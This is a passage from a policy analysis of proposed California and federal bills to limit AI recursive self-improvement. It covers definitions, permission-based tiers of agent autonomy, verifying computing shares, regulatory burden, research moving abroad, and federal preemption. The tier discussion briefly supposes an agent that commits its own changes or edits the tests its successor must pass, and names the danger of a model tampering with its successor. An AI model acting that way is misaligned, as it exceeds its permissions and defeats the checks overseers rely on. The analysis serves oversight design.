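Policy researchers tend to use a narrower definition. Ginns and colleagues reserve the term for AI that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor "without human involvement". The agent in the example does everything except integrate the changes, which it leaves to the engineer. This definition keeps ordinary work out of a ban, but it would let a company avoid the ban by having someone approve each change with a click. An engineer who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. A law that depends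 on human approval therefore has to state what the person must read, understand and be able to refuse.

Jackson, at the Institute for Security and Technology, asks which configurations of AI research call for stronger safeguards. A configuration could include what a model is allowed to do, what it can access, and who checks the result. For example, if an overnight agent can only suggest changes and an engineer reads each one, the work could proceed as routine development. If the agent adds its own changes to the shared code and people read a weekly summary, it might call for closer monitoring. If it can also edit the tests that its successor has to pass, it might call for approval in advance.

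This approach would avoid a dispute over whether any of the three configurations is true recursive self-improvement. It would also suit the danger that a model tampers with its successor, because that danger depends more on the model's permissions than on its research skill. It would do less about an obedient model that speeds up research, because a company could automate a great deal of work in the first configuration. Permissions can also change in minutes, so an inspector would need continuous logs to know which configuration a company was using.

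### Ordinary engineering and regulatory burden

Critics of direct regulation worry that it would catch routine programming. How much that matters depends on the type of rule: the overnight agent would use up a little of the company's allowance under a cap, but could be illegal under a ban. Becker's bill limits the problem by applying to only five labs and, in Data Governance Signal's account, by having officials consider less burdensome options before they intervene. That would protect universities and start-ups, but it would not help an engineer at one of the five labs who cannot tell whether a tool falls under the cap.

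A related complaint is that strict rules benefit the largest companies by keeping competitors out. Mowshowitz replies that the main restrictions would apply only to frontier labs, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Several of their employees have spoken in favour of the bills in a personal capacity, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supports both bills based on what he has heard, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will support them.

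Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a common limit would make safety easier for the companies. He told reporters that developers know the danger but "face so much pressure to stomp on the gas", according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. SB 27 would slow five competitors at the same time, so none would lose ground to the other four, but a sixth company could still gain on all of them.

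### Verifying computing shares

Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about including fractional computing limits among its measures.

A company's report of how it uses its computing power may be inaccurate because the same chips can serve several purposes. Suppose a company reports 10 units of computing power for reducing risk, 40 for research and 50 for customers, but its research agents run on the same servers as its public chatbot and use 10 of the 50 customer units. Its true research share is then 50%, not the reported 40%. The company could make this error honestly if it classifies computing power by server.

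Safety research creates a similar problem. Anthropic's April experiment with Claude agents, for example, was both automated AI research and research on reducing risk. If a company can put such work in either category, it can use one experiment both to stay under the cap and to meet a safety spending minimum.

Becker proposes independent verification. With five companies reporting monthly, evaluators would have 60 reports a year to verify, and Becker said the cost was still under discussion. Checking computing accounts should be much easier than estimating how fast a company's research is progressing, and evaluators could automate much of it. But the state would also need an estimate of that pace before it could find that AI was accelerating dangerously. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic alone, and its assessment left a wide range of uncertainty.

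The state could also implement the bill poorly. The Office of Emergency Services, whose usual work includes earthquakes and wildfires, would have to set limits on frontier research four times a year. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now endorses it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. His argument depends on that forecast, which many researchers would dispute.

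### Research that moves elsewhere

A California cap could also push research out of the state's reach. A developer could rent computing power in another state, pay a company not subject to the cap to do the work, or lose its lead to a developer abroad. Bonta answers that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, according to Focal News. That location gives the state unusual leverage over these companies, since moving a headquarters and its researchers is harder than moving a computation, but it gives the state no leverage over a laboratory in China.

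Ginns and colleagues make this objection most strongly against a moratorium. They argue that a moratorium would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to stop and others could verify that they had, and they see no sign of such an agreement. Khanna's plan partly addresses this objection by having the administration seek enforceable agreements and use selective export controls to make China and other rivals less likely to develop dangerous systems. Until an agreement existed, however, American developers would face a ban that did not apply to their foreign competitors.

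Some international figures want limits before then. In September 2026, a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In a response from the Future of Life Institute, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomes the leaders' recognition that companies cannot manage the risks alone but says "we need more". He endorses a demand from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Since Brakel presents this as a further step, the leaders' call probably does not ask for such a limit, although it may mention AI research.

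Brakel also recommends investing in hardware verification, technology that could support a future agreement between the United States and China. This recommendation is closer than any of the American bills to what *Pacing the Frontier* requested. Hardware verification would also make a domestic cap easier to enforce if inspectors could confirm how a company used its chips without relying on the company's own reports.

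### Federal opposition and timing

California's bills could also face a federal challenge under the December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws, and a limit on research is a more likely target than SB 53's reporting rules. The order cannot by itself cancel a state law, but Congress can override one by statute, and a court might find that a limit on research places too heavy a burden on business in other states.

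The sponsors reply that nobody else is acting. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass similar legislation. That is a good political argument for a state law but would not help much in court. H.R. 10180 contains no clause overriding state rules, so its disclosures could coexist with California's cap.

Political support in California is stronger than it was for SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed that bill, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have both backed new measures, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The legislature begins its main work on January 4, 2027. An ordinary law passed that year would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses passed it as an urgency measure. If Mowshowitz is right that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, an ordinary law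 capping it to slow it down could take effect after it had begun.
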